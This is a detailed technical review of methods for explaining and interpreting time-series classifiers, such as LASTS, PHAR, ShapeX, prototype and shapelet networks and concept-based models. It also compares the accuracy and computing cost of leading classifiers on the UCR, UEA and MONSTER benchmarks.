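*Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes LASTS (Local Agnostic Subsequence-based Time Series Explainer), which generates new series instead of copying from old ones. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a series into a short list of numbers and rebuild the series from them. Small changes to these numbers tend to alter the whole shape coherently, whereas changing single time points tends to produce spikes.

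Spinnato, Guidotti and Monreale set out the procedure in a short article for *ERCIM News*. LASTS compresses the original series, then searches nearby for numbers that produce a series with a different label. It generates many more series around the boundary between the two labels and has the black box label them all. The explanation then has three parts:

- a heatmap, based on how far the original differs from the nearest generated series with another label;
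- examples of generated series with the same label and with a different one;
- rules about which subsequences must be present or absent, taken from a small decision tree trained to reproduce the black box's labels on the generated series.

Unlike a heatmap, the rules can explain a label by something missing, such as a P wave.

For one heartbeat that the black box classified as normal, the examples differed mainly in a V shape near the right-hand end of the series, and the heatmap highlighted the last observations. One rule required a particular subsequence for a normal label, and the other linked its absence to an abnormal label. The heatmap and the rules did not cover exactly the same part of the heartbeat. Spinnato and colleagues consider the explanations complementary, but a doctor given three slightly different explanations might not know which one to follow.

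Spinnato and colleagues report that LASTS gave faithful and stable explanations in benchmarks on 15 datasets. It also works on classifiers that return only a label, such as ROCKET with its usual ridge classifier, whereas CoMTE needs class probabilities. The main risk is that the autoencoder may lose detail. If it can't rebuild a brief notch in the QRS complex, for example, the notch won't appear in any of the generated series, and the rules can't include it. When they wrote their article, Spinnato and colleagues had planned but not yet run tests of whether LASTS helps people make decisions.

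### From attribution scores to interval rules

PHAR (Post-hoc Attribution Rules) turns SHAP or LIME scores into conditions on the signal's values. It keeps the time points with the highest scores, for instance the top tenth. It then randomly varies the values at those points, runs the model on each variation, and searches for a range at each point within which the model's label stays the same. Joining the ranges with "and" gives a rule, such as "if reading 10 is above 50 and reading 11 is below 10, the machine is failing".

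*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* judges a rule by two measures:

coverage = test series that satisfy the rule ÷ all test series

confidence = covered series with the same predicted label ÷ all covered series.

Confidence is measured against the model's predictions, so a rule can have 100% confidence even if the model is wrong about every patient the rule covers. The main score multiplies coverage by confidence, with penalties for rules that cover under 1% of cases, have confidence below 50% or contain more than ten conditions.

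SHAP and LIME often lead to different rules for the same series, so PHAR can also merge them. It can keep only the conditions the rules share, pool all the conditions, fit a sparse linear model to select a few, or choose the best rule. It can include rules from Anchor, an older method that finds if-then rules by querying the black box directly.

Two rules for the same ECG200 heartbeat show the trade-off between detail and coverage. Anchor's rule has two conditions: reading 42 is at most 0.58 and reading 51 is at most 0.23, in standard deviations from the mean. It covers 20% of the test series, and the model gives 90% of those the same label. The SHAP rule has 14 conditions and covers 2% of the test series, with 100% confidence. The test set was a quarter of ECG200's 200 series, so the 2% is a single series. That series is the heartbeat the rule was written to explain, so the confidence has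 to be 100%.

On 43 datasets, PHAR's merging of rules from several explainers generally brought no significant gain over Anchor on the main score, although the better merging methods improved on the individual explainers they started from. Pooling all the rules raised the average rule length from 23.6 to 42.6 conditions, which is too many for a person to keep in mind. None of the three explainers finished on more than two thirds of the datasets in the time available, and no domain experts judged the rules. The rules also refer to fixed positions in the series, so they suit only series that are already aligned.

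### Giving credit to whole patterns

ShapeX learns a few shapelets and looks for them anywhere in a new series, rather than at fixed positions. During training, it adjusts the shapelets so that they help predict the label, resemble real stretches of signal, and differ from one another. In a new series, it marks the segments that match a shapelet well and gives each one a Shapley value. To calculate these values, it replaces segments with a straight line between their two ends, because replacing them with zeros can cause sudden jumps.

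*ShapeX* tested this on short ECGs that a network had classified by whether they showed atrial fibrillation. The score combined precision (the share of highlighted points that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant points that are highlighted), with 1 being perfect. ShapeX scored 0.72, TimeX++ 0.66 and Integrated Gradients 0.42. Without the training term that makes shapelets resemble real stretches of the signal, ShapeX's score fell to 0.24.

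However, the "relevant" points were the QRS complexes, which the researchers marked because of their clinical importance. Nobody had established that the network used them, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The choice is debatable even on clinical grounds, since it leaves out the missing P waves. A second experiment, on 112 UCR datasets, is more relevant to faithfulness. It removed the points with the lowest scores first, and the black box's performance held up best on average with ShapeX's scores.

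### The same pattern in a different context

A sharp rise in heart rate means one thing during exercise and another at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, argue that explanation methods usually score a pattern without regard to the rest of the series. CoLaX extends ShapeX with a second network that summarises the whole series. The summary sets a weight *w* for each learned pattern, and a further signal *c* varies over time:

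adjusted match = *w* × match × (1 + α*c*).

CoLaX computes Shapley values only for segments whose adjusted match passes a threshold. For example, with α = 0, a pattern may match two series equally well at 0.8 but have a weight of 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The adjusted matches are then 0.72 and 0.24, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps the segment only in the first series. Context thus affects which segments CoLaX scores, but the black box's responses determine each score.

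This helped a great deal on four artificial datasets in which the label depended on the number or type of patterns in the series. CoLaX averaged 0.89 on the combined precision and recall score, compared with about 0.69 for ShapeX. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the context weights with fixed ones, the average fell to 0.64, so the improvement didn't come only from having extra weights to learn. On the atrial fibrillation data, the score rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, and ShapeX did better on separate measures of precision and recall. No method won consistently on the UCR datasets.

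CoLaX's final heatmap also leaves out much of what the context network contributes. It shows the size of each segment's score, but not whether the segment counted for or against the label. A doctor would have to look at the context weights separately, and these have no names such as "exercise" or "rest".

Zhang and colleagues also compared the patterns that the two methods learned from ECG5000, the heartbeat dataset in the LASTS example. ShapeX concentrated on the last ten or so of the 140 points, where stretching and cutting the beats may have left artefacts. CoLaX concentrated on the QRS complex and T wave, which Zhang and colleagues count in its favour. But they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show what the black box uses, because both methods learn their patterns separately from it. If a black box did rely on the artefacts, an explainer that ignored them would look more sensible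 but be less faithful. LASTS's heatmap for a different black box also highlighted the end of the heartbeat, so this is a real possibility.

### What a rule or counterfactual establishes

Counterfactuals are easier to check than heatmap scores, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered series through it and confirm that the label changes. But this confirms the result for only that one series, and people will naturally draw a wider conclusion from it.

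After seeing Native Guide's counterfactual for the crimping press, an engineer might conclude that a curve is sound whenever its third and fourth readings are at most 1. The curve (0, 4, 1, 1, 0, 1) meets that condition, but the classifier labels it faulty because readings 2 to 4 add up to 6. Although the counterfactual was correct, the engineer's rule ignores the second reading. PHAR's coverage and confidence give some warning of this problem, but only for curves like those in the test set. The rule could fail much more often on curves from a new press or a new type of wire.

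One remedy is to let people try more changes. Schlegel and colleagues built a system in which a user can edit a series and see both the new prediction and where the edited series lies among the others. With it, the engineer could raise the second reading herself and discover that her rule was incomplete.

No number of edits would show what causes the fault in the press. ShapeX estimates an effect on the model's prediction, not on the true outcome, so its claim to reveal causal relationships is narrower than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues state that CoLaX establishes neither causality nor clinical validity.

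Delaney and colleagues are less careful in one example, where they imagine telling a cardiologist that if a patient's normal heartbeat changes to the counterfactual one, the patient is having a heart attack. The method shows only that the network would classify the counterfactual heartbeat as a heart attack. The difference between the network's classification and the patient's condition matters even more when people use counterfactuals as advice, a use that Schlegel and Seidl discuss. A refused borrower may be able to pay off a debt, but a patient can't change an ECG directly, and a drug that removes a spike from the recording might do nothing for the heart. Similarly, to find out whether a lower peak force makes a better joint, the engineer has to adjust the press, crimp some wires and pull them apart.

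## Deep networks built to be interpretable

Native Guide, PHAR and ShapeX explain an already trained network, so their explanations of it can be wrong. A third group of researchers changes the network before training. They keep the deep layers that find patterns in the raw signal, but make the decision pass through a part that a person can inspect, such as a comparison with an example or a sum of scores. Rudin's call for interpretable models allowed for such designs, but they differ a lot in how much they reveal.

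### Comparing a heartbeat with learned examples

Rudin's bird classifier is a prototype network, and the same design works for time series. The network turns a heartbeat into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for a few prototypes, which it learned during training. Each comparison gives a similarity *s*ₖ, and the score for a class is

score = Σₖ *w*ₖ *s*ₖ.

Suppose a heartbeat has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype from a patient with atrial fibrillation and 0.3 to one from a healthy person. If the prototypes have weights of 2 and −1, the score for atrial fibrillation is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.5. If each prototype corresponds to a real stretch of a training series, the program can show the doctor both examples.

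This is much shorter than the global explanation for a nearest-neighbour classifier. As with the birds, though, a picture of two matched heartbeats doesn't show why the network scored them as similar. They might match only because both came from the same noisy recorder. Only trials with clinicians can show whether such comparisons improve their decisions.

### Shapelets with a black box in reserve

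*Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares shapelets with the signal itself. Its model, InterpGN, combines a readable shapelet classifier with an ordinary deep network that is used when the shapelets don't give a clear answer.

For each shapelet, the readable part computes

*p*ₖ = the largest value, over all windows, of exp(−(*ε* × distance)²).

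This is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one, and *ε* controls how quickly it falls. In the earlier example, series A was at distance 0 from the shapelet (1, 3, 1) and series B at distance 2. With *ε* = 1, A gets 1 and B gets 0.02. The score for class *c* is then

*r*_c = Σₖ *w*_c,ₖ *p*ₖ.

A positive weight means series in the class should contain the shapelet, and a negative weight means they shouldn't. In the ECG200 heartbeat data, for example, a downward slope counted as evidence of reduced blood flow to the heart, and an upward slope as evidence of a normal beat.

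The gate converts these scores into probabilities *q*_c and measures how confident the readable part is. With *C* classes,

*η* = (*C* × Σ *q*_c² − 1) / (*C* − 1),

final scores = *η* × (shapelet scores) + (1 − *η*) × (black-box scores).

The value of *η* is 0 if all classes are equally likely and 1 if one class has all the probability. If two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, *η* is 0.64, so the black box gets 36% of the weight. In use, the program can ignore the black box completely whenever *η* exceeds a chosen threshold.

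Wen and colleagues include the black box because the shapelet part records whether a shape occurs but not when or how often, and it can miss patterns in the frequency domain. They report that the combined model outperforms state-of-the-art methods on the UEA archive, but this result doesn't measure how well the interpretable shapelet part classifies on its own.

Lee, Lee and Lee (2026), in *INSHAPE*, tested the shapelet part by itself. It averaged 74% accuracy on 128 UCR datasets and 73% on 30 UEA datasets, while their own model averaged 84% and 74%. As competitors, they had less reason to get the best results from it. More worryingly for its readability, the three most heavily weighted shapelets gave only 42% accuracy on the UCR datasets. The full set performed much better but covered 98% of the average series, partly because some shapelets are 80% as long as the series. Still, an explanation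 such as "this recording contains these two shapes" clearly describes only a small part of the model's reasoning.

INSHAPE instead chooses different segments for each series. It cuts each series where its behaviour changes and keeps only some of the segments, an average of 2.4 on the UCR datasets. It then replaces the rest with zeros and passes the result to a deep network. Lee and colleagues therefore say that the final classification depends only on the selected segments, which together cover about half the series.

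However, the deep network is still a black box, so the user learns which segments it received but not how it used them. The choice of segments could also carry information about the label. If the program kept the first segment only for patients with atrial fibrillation, the network could predict the label from the position of the zeros.

### Scores that add up to the prediction

Many deep classifiers compute features at every time point, average them over the whole series, and then score the classes. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) scores the classes at each time point first. In multiple-instance learning, a label belongs to a whole collection, and the model must identify the members responsible for it. Here the collection is a series and its members are the time points.

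In the best version of their method, MILLET, each time point *t* gets a class score *y*ₜ and an attention weight *a*ₜ between 0 and 1. For a series of *T* points,

prediction score = (1/*T*) Σₜ *a*ₜ *y*ₜ.

If three time points have scores of 4, 1 and −2 for atrial fibrillation and attention weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, multiplying each score by its weight gives 3.6, 0.1 and −1.0. The average of these products, 0.9, is the prediction score. The heatmap shows the same products, so it is made from the values used to calculate the label.

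Early and colleagues applied this to three standard networks on 85 UCR datasets. Average accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.6% with the readable step, though they also changed how the networks treat the ends of a series and added information about position, which may account for some of the gain. The heatmaps scored lower on the study's test of explanation quality as the networks became more complex and more accurate.

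In one example, MILLET classified a household appliance as a washing machine from its electricity use. It scored long periods just above zero as evidence for this label and short spikes as evidence against it, apparently because the network associated spikes with tumble dryers. A user can learn from these scores without knowing how the network computed them.

AnchorMoE, by Xie and colleagues, adds up contributions from short stretches, or patches, instead of single time points. (It is unrelated to the rule-finding method called Anchor.) The program sends each patch *p* to a few small networks called experts, and the score for class *c* is

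*u*_c = Σ_p *π*_p Σ_r *w*_p,r *κ*_p,r *o*_p,r,c.

Here *o* is the score from expert *r*, *w* is the share of the patch's weight given to that expert, and *κ* is a learned estimate of the expert's reliability on that patch. The last factor, *π*, is the weight of the patch relative to all the others. Each expert's "anchor" is the average of the patches it receives. Training penalises similar anchors, so the experts tend to specialise in different patterns.

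On 18 UEA datasets, AnchorMoE had an average accuracy rank of 1.42 among ten classifiers, and the next best had 4.39. On heart sounds, for instance, it was 81.0% accurate, compared with 79.2% for the best black box. This is a strong result, but the other classifiers have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the additive form itself raises or lowers accuracy. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that adding up separate patches limits how well the model can capture interactions between them, and that a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that the model's reasons are good.

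### A curve for each measurement

Additive networks work best when each channel already means something. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, learn a curve *f*ₘ for each channel *m*, which converts a reading such as heart rate into a contribution. Their model, GATSM, then weights the contributions by time. In its simplest form, the output at time *t* is

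output = Σᵤ Σₘ *a*ₜ,ᵤ × *f*ₘ(*x*ᵤ,ₘ),

where *x*ᵤ,ₘ is the reading at an earlier or current time *u*, and *a*ₜ,ᵤ is the attention given to that time. The full model adds together several sums like this.

A doctor could inspect the curve for heart rate, the weight given to each hour, and the contribution of each reading. Kim and colleagues compared GATSM with a Transformer, a black-box network that also uses attention, and with simpler additive or linear models that received only the last reading:

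| Task | Measure | GATSM | Transformer | Best readable model, last reading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | AUROC | 0.843 | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Death in hospital | AUROC | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.854 |
| Sepsis | AUROC | 0.797 | 0.789 | 0.802 |
| Astronomical objects | Accuracy | 0.570 | 0.679 | 0.408 |
| Hand signals | Accuracy | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.247 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. GATSM matched the Transformer on the two intensive-care tasks, but so did models with no information about earlier hours, so these tasks are weak evidence of whether an interpretable network can handle patterns over time. The hand signals are better evidence, because the last reading was almost useless and GATSM still came close to the Transformer. GATSM did clearly worse than the Transformer on the astronomical data, which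 Kim and colleagues think depend on interactions that additive models can't capture.

The curves can also reveal unexpected behaviour in a model. In an air pollution model, GATSM's estimate of airborne particles began to fall when sulphur dioxide rose above a certain level, although high sulphur dioxide normally goes with dirty air. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model had too few training examples at those levels or that other measurements interfered. An engineer who saw that curve would know not to trust the model's estimates at those levels.

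### A reusable vocabulary of shapes

Unlike InterpGN, which learns new shapelets for every dataset, VQShape learns one vocabulary for many datasets. It is a foundation model, a large model that researchers pretrain on many datasets and reuse for new tasks. *Abstracted Shapes as Tokens* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an adult and a child making the same gesture while wearing a motion sensor. Their signals may differ in height, size and duration, so a shapelet model might need several shapelets for one gesture.

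VQShape represents a stretch of signal as a token with five parts: a shape code, average level, scale, starting point and length. The code is one of 512, and a decoder can convert it into the shape it stands for. The model is trained to reconstruct the whole series from its tokens and to make each decoded shape resemble the stretch it describes.

To classify a series, VQShape can produce 64 tokens per channel and count how often each code occurs. A simple classifier then learns weights for the counts. Wen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of black-box pretrained models, without training VQShape further.

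The counts are easy to read but leave out the other four parts of each token, so they may not show a raised segment or an uneven rhythm. The method can keep all five parts, but Wen and colleagues consider that version less interpretable.

The position of a token can also be misleading, because the layers that produce the token process the whole series. A token for the start of a recording may therefore contain information from the end. Wen and colleagues limit this by allowing only eight numbers for each code. *A Unified Shape-Aware Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* presents UniShape, a more recent foundation model that combines informative shapes of several lengths.

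A vocabulary of learned codes doesn't by itself make a classifier interpretable. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld et al., 2026) also turns series into learned codes, but feeds them into a deep classifier, so it still needs a post-hoc method such as Integrated Gradients or LIME to identify which codes mattered. The resulting explanations are shorter than those for raw signals.

### Computing with the engineer's own variables

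De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most of this work solves the wrong problem. They distinguish structural opacity, where people can't follow how a model computes its output, from semantic opacity, where its steps don't correspond to anything an expert would reason about. A model can have simple equations and still be semantically opaque if nobody knows what its variables mean.

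De Felice and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts equipment failure from temperature. An engineer would think about overheating (temperature above a critical level), thermal stress (total exposure to high temperatures) and degradation (wear caused by that stress). They want the model to compute these concepts and base its prediction on them.

Suppose a machine overheats above 90 degrees, and four hourly readings are 85, 95, 100 and 88. If stress is the sum of the degrees above 90, it rises from 0 to 5 to 15 and then stays there. If each unit of stress causes 0.2% wear, degradation reaches 3%, and a model that warns at 2% would predict failure. An engineer could check each step and might dispute the 0.2% figure.

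De Felice and colleagues call this semantic alignment. It requires the model's variables to match the expert's concepts and the relations between those variables to satisfy the expert's constraints, for instance that more stress never reduces wear. If a dense neural network connected stress to degradation, the engineer could read both values but not see how one led to the other.

A concept such as overheating describes the present, but an engineer may also want to forecast thermal stress. The variable that represents thermal stress must then keep its meaning after the model has updated it many times. Suppose a network loses 2% of its stored stress at each hourly update, although the real total never falls. The error is negligible after one hour, but after 50 hours only 36% of the original stress remains in the model, and the variable labelled "thermal stress" no longer represents it accurately.

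To prevent this, De Felice and colleagues suggest training a model to minimise

*α* × (prediction error) + *β* × (error in current concepts) + *γ* × (error in future concepts).

The last term penalises drift. An aligned model would also be easier to correct, because the engineer could edit the stress value directly, which a heatmap does not allow. If the reading of 100 came from a faulty sensor and the true temperature was 92, the engineer could change the stress from 15 to 7. Degradation would fall to 1.4%, the warning would disappear, and later forecasts would start from the corrected value.

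### Concept labels and leakage

Training with this formula can be laborious because someone must supply the correct value of each concept, possibly at every time step. In the example, a program can calculate overheating and stress from the temperature, but measuring wear may require stopping the machine and taking it apart. In medicine, a cardiologist might have to mark the P waves in thousands of recordings.

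De Felice and colleagues reply that language models can propose and label concepts, that other tools can find candidate concepts inside trained networks, and that experts can label only every *n*th time step. Known relations between concepts can also replace some labels. These methods would reduce the work of labelling, but a mistaken automatic label would teach the model the wrong meaning, so experts would still have to check a sample.

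Another objection is that a list of concepts, like a list of hand-made features, may be incomplete. If a machine sometimes fails because sudden cooling cracks a seal, a model limited to these three concepts will miss those failures.

De Felice and colleagues think people exaggerate the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They cite concept-based models that matched black boxes, and a language model that matched others trained on 2 to 16 times as much data. This evidence comes mainly from images and text, and their paper proposes a design for time-series models but doesn't present a tested classifier. They also suggest adding a side path to carry information the concepts leave out.

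The side path creates a new problem called concept leakage. During training, the model may learn to send information through the side path even when a concept should carry it. If the engineer corrects the thermal stress from 15 to 7, the warning may stay on because the side path still carries the false reading of 100 degrees. The concepts would then look right on the screen but have little effect on the prediction.

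Leakage can happen even without a side path. If the model passes on a concept as a decimal instead of yes or no, small differences in the decimal can carry unrelated information. For example, an engineer might read both 0.81 and 0.84 as "overheating", while the next layer uses the difference to distinguish two types of machine.

De Felice and colleagues acknowledge leakage through side paths and regard controlling it over time as an open problem. A buyer could at least change a concept to see whether the prediction changes as expected, and switch off the side path to measure how much accuracy falls. The model doesn't need the side path if accuracy hardly falls, but a large drop means the concepts explain only part of the model's success.

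### When the layers beneath stay opaque

Most of these designs put a readable final step on top of many opaque layers. Whether that step explains the decision depends on what a person can check without trusting those layers. A person can check a shapelet match in InterpGN by laying the shapelet over the recording and measuring the distance. They can also check a well-defined concept such as a P wave, even if an opaque network estimated it. A prototype similarity of 0.9 is harder to check because the network defines the scale internally.

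A high score at one place in a series doesn't prove that the evidence was only there, even when the scores add up exactly to the class score. The class activation maps described earlier also average to the class score, apart from a constant, and they come from ordinary black boxes. MILLET's scores have the same limitation because the network computes the features behind each one from a stretch of signal around that time point. In AnchorMoE, each patch also carries a summary of how it relates to the whole series.

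Attention weights are especially easy to misread. Hahn and colleagues describe a long-running dispute in which Jain and Wallace questioned whether the weights correspond to a model's decisions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that they can still be useful in the right context. To see why both sides have a point, suppose two readings in a model like GATSM have values of 2 and 4 after passing through their curves, and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They contribute 1.5 and 1 to the output of 2.5.

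The original contributions add up exactly to the output, but they don show how the output would change if the patient's readings changed, because the attention weights also depend on the readings. If the first value dropped to zero, a doctor might expect the output to fall to 1. But if the weights changed to 0.25 and 0.75, the output would be 0 + 3 = 3, so removing a positive contribution would have raised it.

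The gate in InterpGN explains even less, because it shows how much weight the black box received but not what it detected in the signal. The gate also measures only the shapelet part's confidence, which can be high when the label is wrong. The black box has more influence when this confidence is low, so a doctor gets the least explanation for the patients whose recordings are hardest to classify.

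## What interpretability costs in accuracy and computing time

Designers of interpretable networks usually run their own tests, on datasets and against competitors they choose. Running many classifiers on the same data under the same rules is a better way to measure how much accuracy is lost to interpretability. Middlehurst and colleagues did this with about 40 classifiers on 112 UCR datasets. They split each dataset into training and test series in 30 different ways, keeping the class proportions the same, and averaged the test accuracy.

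### The comparison on 112 datasets

| Classifier | What it uses | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | A vote among four large classifiers | 0.891 |
| MultiROCKET-Hydra | Random filters and a linear model | 0.884 |
| RDST | Random shapelets and a linear model | 0.876 |
| H-InceptionTime | Five deep networks | 0.876 |
| MrSQM | Symbolic words and a linear model | 0.863 |
| Time Series Forest | Many trees on means, variances and slopes | 0.802 |
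| Random Shapelet Forest | Many shapelet trees | 0.801 |
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | The most similar past case | 0.756 |

(Hydra sorts random filters into groups and counts how often each one matches the series best within its group. MultiROCKET-Hydra adds these counts to MultiROCKET's features.)

Deep learning has almost no accuracy advantage in time-series classification. H-InceptionTime, the best of the deep classifiers, has the same mean accuracy as RDST, which beat it on 58 datasets, lost on 51 and drew on three. HIVE-COTE 2.0, which contains no deep network, is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than both. But RDST and HIVE-COTE 2.0 are also black boxes. RDST compares each series with thousands of shapelets, and nobody can follow how HIVE-COTE 2.0 reaches its predictions either, so these results don't show that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes.

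Readable models lose much more accuracy. Nearest neighbour with DTW is 13.5 points behind HIVE-COTE 2.0, making about 24 mistakes per 100 series instead of 11. Middlehurst and colleagues didn't test individual shapelet trees, which would be easier to read, but their results for forests allow a rough estimate. The two forests in the table average about 0.80 accuracy, as does a random forest on the 22 statistics of Catch22. A forest usually beats a single tree of the same kind, so a small shapelet tree would probably average less than 0.80. A careful search for the best shapelets might make up some of the difference, because the forest picks its candidates at random.

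MrSQM is a possible compromise, with accuracy less than three points below that of HIVE-COTE 2.0. A version limited to SAX words would be easier to explain but might be less accurate.

The 13.5-point gap is for an off-the-shelf readable classifier. Middlehurst and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms that use no prior knowledge of the problem, so they ran the same ones on heartbeats, image outlines and household electricity use. Rudin's argument depends on meaningful features such as heart rate, but none of the classifiers in the table started from such features. Engineers can adapt both readable classifiers and black boxes to a task, so the gap on a real problem could be smaller or larger.

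### Ranks on electrocardiograms

Middlehurst and colleagues compared the best classifier from each of eight families on ECG datasets by average rank, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset. HIVE-COTE 2.0 (2.14) and MultiROCKET-Hydra (2.43) ranked highest, followed by RDST (4.29), WEASEL 2.0 (4.43) and H-InceptionTime (4.57). QUANT, a forest that uses quantiles of many intervals, averaged 5.00, and FreshPRINCE, which computes nearly 800 statistics of the whole series, averaged 5.71. Proximity Forest was last with 7.43.

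These ranks are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven datasets. They also don't measure how many more patients the first-place classifier labels correctly than the fifth-place one.

Proximity Forest came last on ECGs, so nearest neighbour with DTW, which is simpler and more readable, probably does badly on them too. Both methods compare whole series with stored examples, but Proximity Forest uses ten similar distances as well as DTW, and its mean accuracy on the 112 datasets is eight points higher. It possibly does badly on ECGs because warping can even out an irregular rhythm.

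### Newer models

Several models have since matched the accuracy of HIVE-COTE 2.0 in a fraction of the computing time. *RocketPFN* (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026) replaces ROCKET's linear model with TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. TabPFN takes in the labelled training examples together with the unlabelled ones and predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. TabPFN can handle about 2,000 features, so RocketPFN divides ROCKET's 20,000 into ten groups, makes a prediction from each and averages the probabilities.

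On 92 UCR datasets with at most ten classes, RocketPFN and HIVE-COTE 2.0 both averaged 0.900, while ordinary ROCKET averaged 0.882. HIVE-COTE 2.0 scores higher here than in the table because the datasets differ. RocketPFN took a median of 30.6 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU) for each split of a dataset into training and test series, whereas the published times for HIVE-COTE 2.0 come from ordinary processors.

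O'Rourke and colleagues also gave TabPFN the raw measurements as if they were columns in a table. On a dataset where one class has a short triangular pulse at a random position in the noise, its accuracy was no better than chance with the raw measurements but almost perfect with features from 1,000 random filters.

*CADENCE* (Mapunda, 2026) gets a similar result without a pretrained network. It trains a linear model on MiniROCKET features and a forest on interval statistics, tests both on part of the training data, and then uses the better one or a weighted blend. Its accuracy averaged 0.886 on 109 datasets, which was not significantly different from the 0.890 of HIVE-COTE 2.0. Runs averaged 17.5 seconds on a dual-core processor.

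Results for foundation models depend heavily on how people use them. The approach that needs the least computation is to freeze the model's weights and train a small classifier on its outputs. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) tested seven frozen models on the UEA archive. On the 24 multivariate datasets that every method could handle, ROCKET averaged 0.754, and the best foundation model, Mantis, averaged 0.731. The comparison slightly favours ROCKET, because each foundation model's score is an average over four small classifiers, some of which suited it better than others.

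Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim also replaced the pretrained weights with random ones. Pretraining added only 2.58 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the gain was significant for just one of the seven models after correction for multiple tests. Much of a frozen model's accuracy therefore seems to come from its architecture, much as ROCKET's random filters are useful without training.

Fine-tuning, which continues to train the foundation model on the new dataset, works much better. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned UniShape had an average rank of 4.47 among 21 methods on 128 UCR datasets, ahead of HIVE-COTE 2.0 at 5.16. The paper's method, R2R, also searches a library of 100,000 series for ones similar to the input and combines their features with the network's, which improved UniShape's average rank to 3.01.

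That is the best evidence so far that deep models have overtaken traditional ones on the archive, but it probably overstates how well they would do on a new problem. Liu and colleagues used only the official split of each dataset, and their library comes from pretraining data that includes the archive's training series. A hospital with an unusual type of recording would have no such library. Liu and colleagues also tested R2R on 30 more datasets, and it ranked first among frozen models. These appear to be the 30 that Middlehurst and colleagues assembled, and 15 of those are cleaned-up versions of problems already in the UCR archive.

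*TIMEE* (Küken, Hoo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overlap by pretraining a small in-context model only on artificial series. The model reads time series directly, and on the 128 UCR datasets it had the best average rank by AUROC and the third best by accuracy. It also did best on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, so its probabilities may be more useful to a doctor than those of a slightly more accurate model. However, Küken and colleagues didn't compare it with HIVE-COTE 2.0 or MultiROCKET-Hydra.

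All these newer models are black boxes. They make high accuracy much cheaper, but that doesn't help someone who needs to read the model.

### What an average over small datasets hides

The archives mostly test how well a classifier learns from very few examples. Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025), in *MONSTER*, calculate that 142 commonly used univariate datasets have a median training set of 217 series. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their ECG network on more than 10,000 times as many.

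With 217 examples, a flexible model can easily learn chance patterns in the sample, and a different sample would give a different model, a problem statisticians call variance. Ensembles and penalties on large weights reduce variance, and nearly all the leading classifiers use one or the other. With millions of examples, variance matters less, and the bigger danger is that a model is too rigid to represent the true pattern. There are signs of this even within the archive, where H-InceptionTime's average rank among the eight family winners improves from 5.20 on datasets with fewer than 100 training series to 3.86 on those with at least 700.

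An average can also hide large differences on individual tasks. RocketPFN and HIVE-COTE 2.0 tie over 92 datasets, but on the ECG dataset CinCECGTorso, RocketPFN scored 88.5% and HIVE-COTE 2.0 scored 99.8%. QUANT ranked first of eight in one category of movement data and seventh in another.

Some apparent wins mean very little. Mapunda lists the Earthquakes dataset among CADENCE's successes because CADENCE beat HIVE-COTE 2.0 there by five points over the 30 splits. But on the original split, CADENCE's 74.8% accuracy is exactly what a program would get by always predicting the more common class.

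Accuracy also does not measure how confident a classifier is. RDST and MultiROCKET-Hydra end in a linear model that returns only a label, and their mean AUROCs are 0.907 and 0.913, compared with 0.968 for HIVE-COTE 2.0. Nearest neighbour with DTW also does badly on this measure, at 0.820. MrSQM is less accurate than RDST but has an AUROC of 0.959, so it could be the better choice of the two for a clinic that wanted to lower its alarm threshold to miss fewer patients. MrSQM is also easier to explain than RDST.

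One problem with these comparisons is that researchers developed HIVE-COTE over several years by checking each change against the same datasets. On the 30 datasets that Middlehurst and colleagues added, it was no longer clearly ahead of RDST, QUANT or FreshPRINCE. Only one of the added datasets comes from finance, and its task is to predict whether a share price will jump after an earnings report. The 30 train-test splits balance the classes but don't keep each patient's series together, so series from one patient can end up in both the training and test sets.

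### Large datasets

Dempster and colleagues built the MONSTER collection to correct the bias towards small datasets. It has 29 datasets with between about 10,000 and 59 million series each. They trained seven classifiers on it, five of which appear here:

| Classifier | Mean error | Total training time |
|---|---|---|
| QUANT | 18.8% | 20 hours on four processor cores |
| ConvTran (filters and attention) | 19.5% | 5 days 6 hours on a GPU |
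| H-InceptionTime | 19.7% | 6 days 6 hours on a GPU |
| Hydra | 22.7% | 48 minutes on a GPU |
| Trees on the raw measurements | 27.4% | 5 hours on four processor cores |

Deep networks do better here than on the small archives, but they are not clearly the most accurate. H-InceptionTime had a lower error than Hydra on 24 of the 29 datasets, which makes random filters with a linear model much less attractive when data are plentiful. It had a lower error than QUANT on 17 datasets and a higher one on 12. QUANT still has the lower average error, partly because the deep networks did poorly on some satellite data. None of the differences among the top three is statistically significant. Dempster and colleagues limited training to about 24 hours for each part of the test, or one pass through the data if that took longer, which may have held the networks back on the largest datasets.

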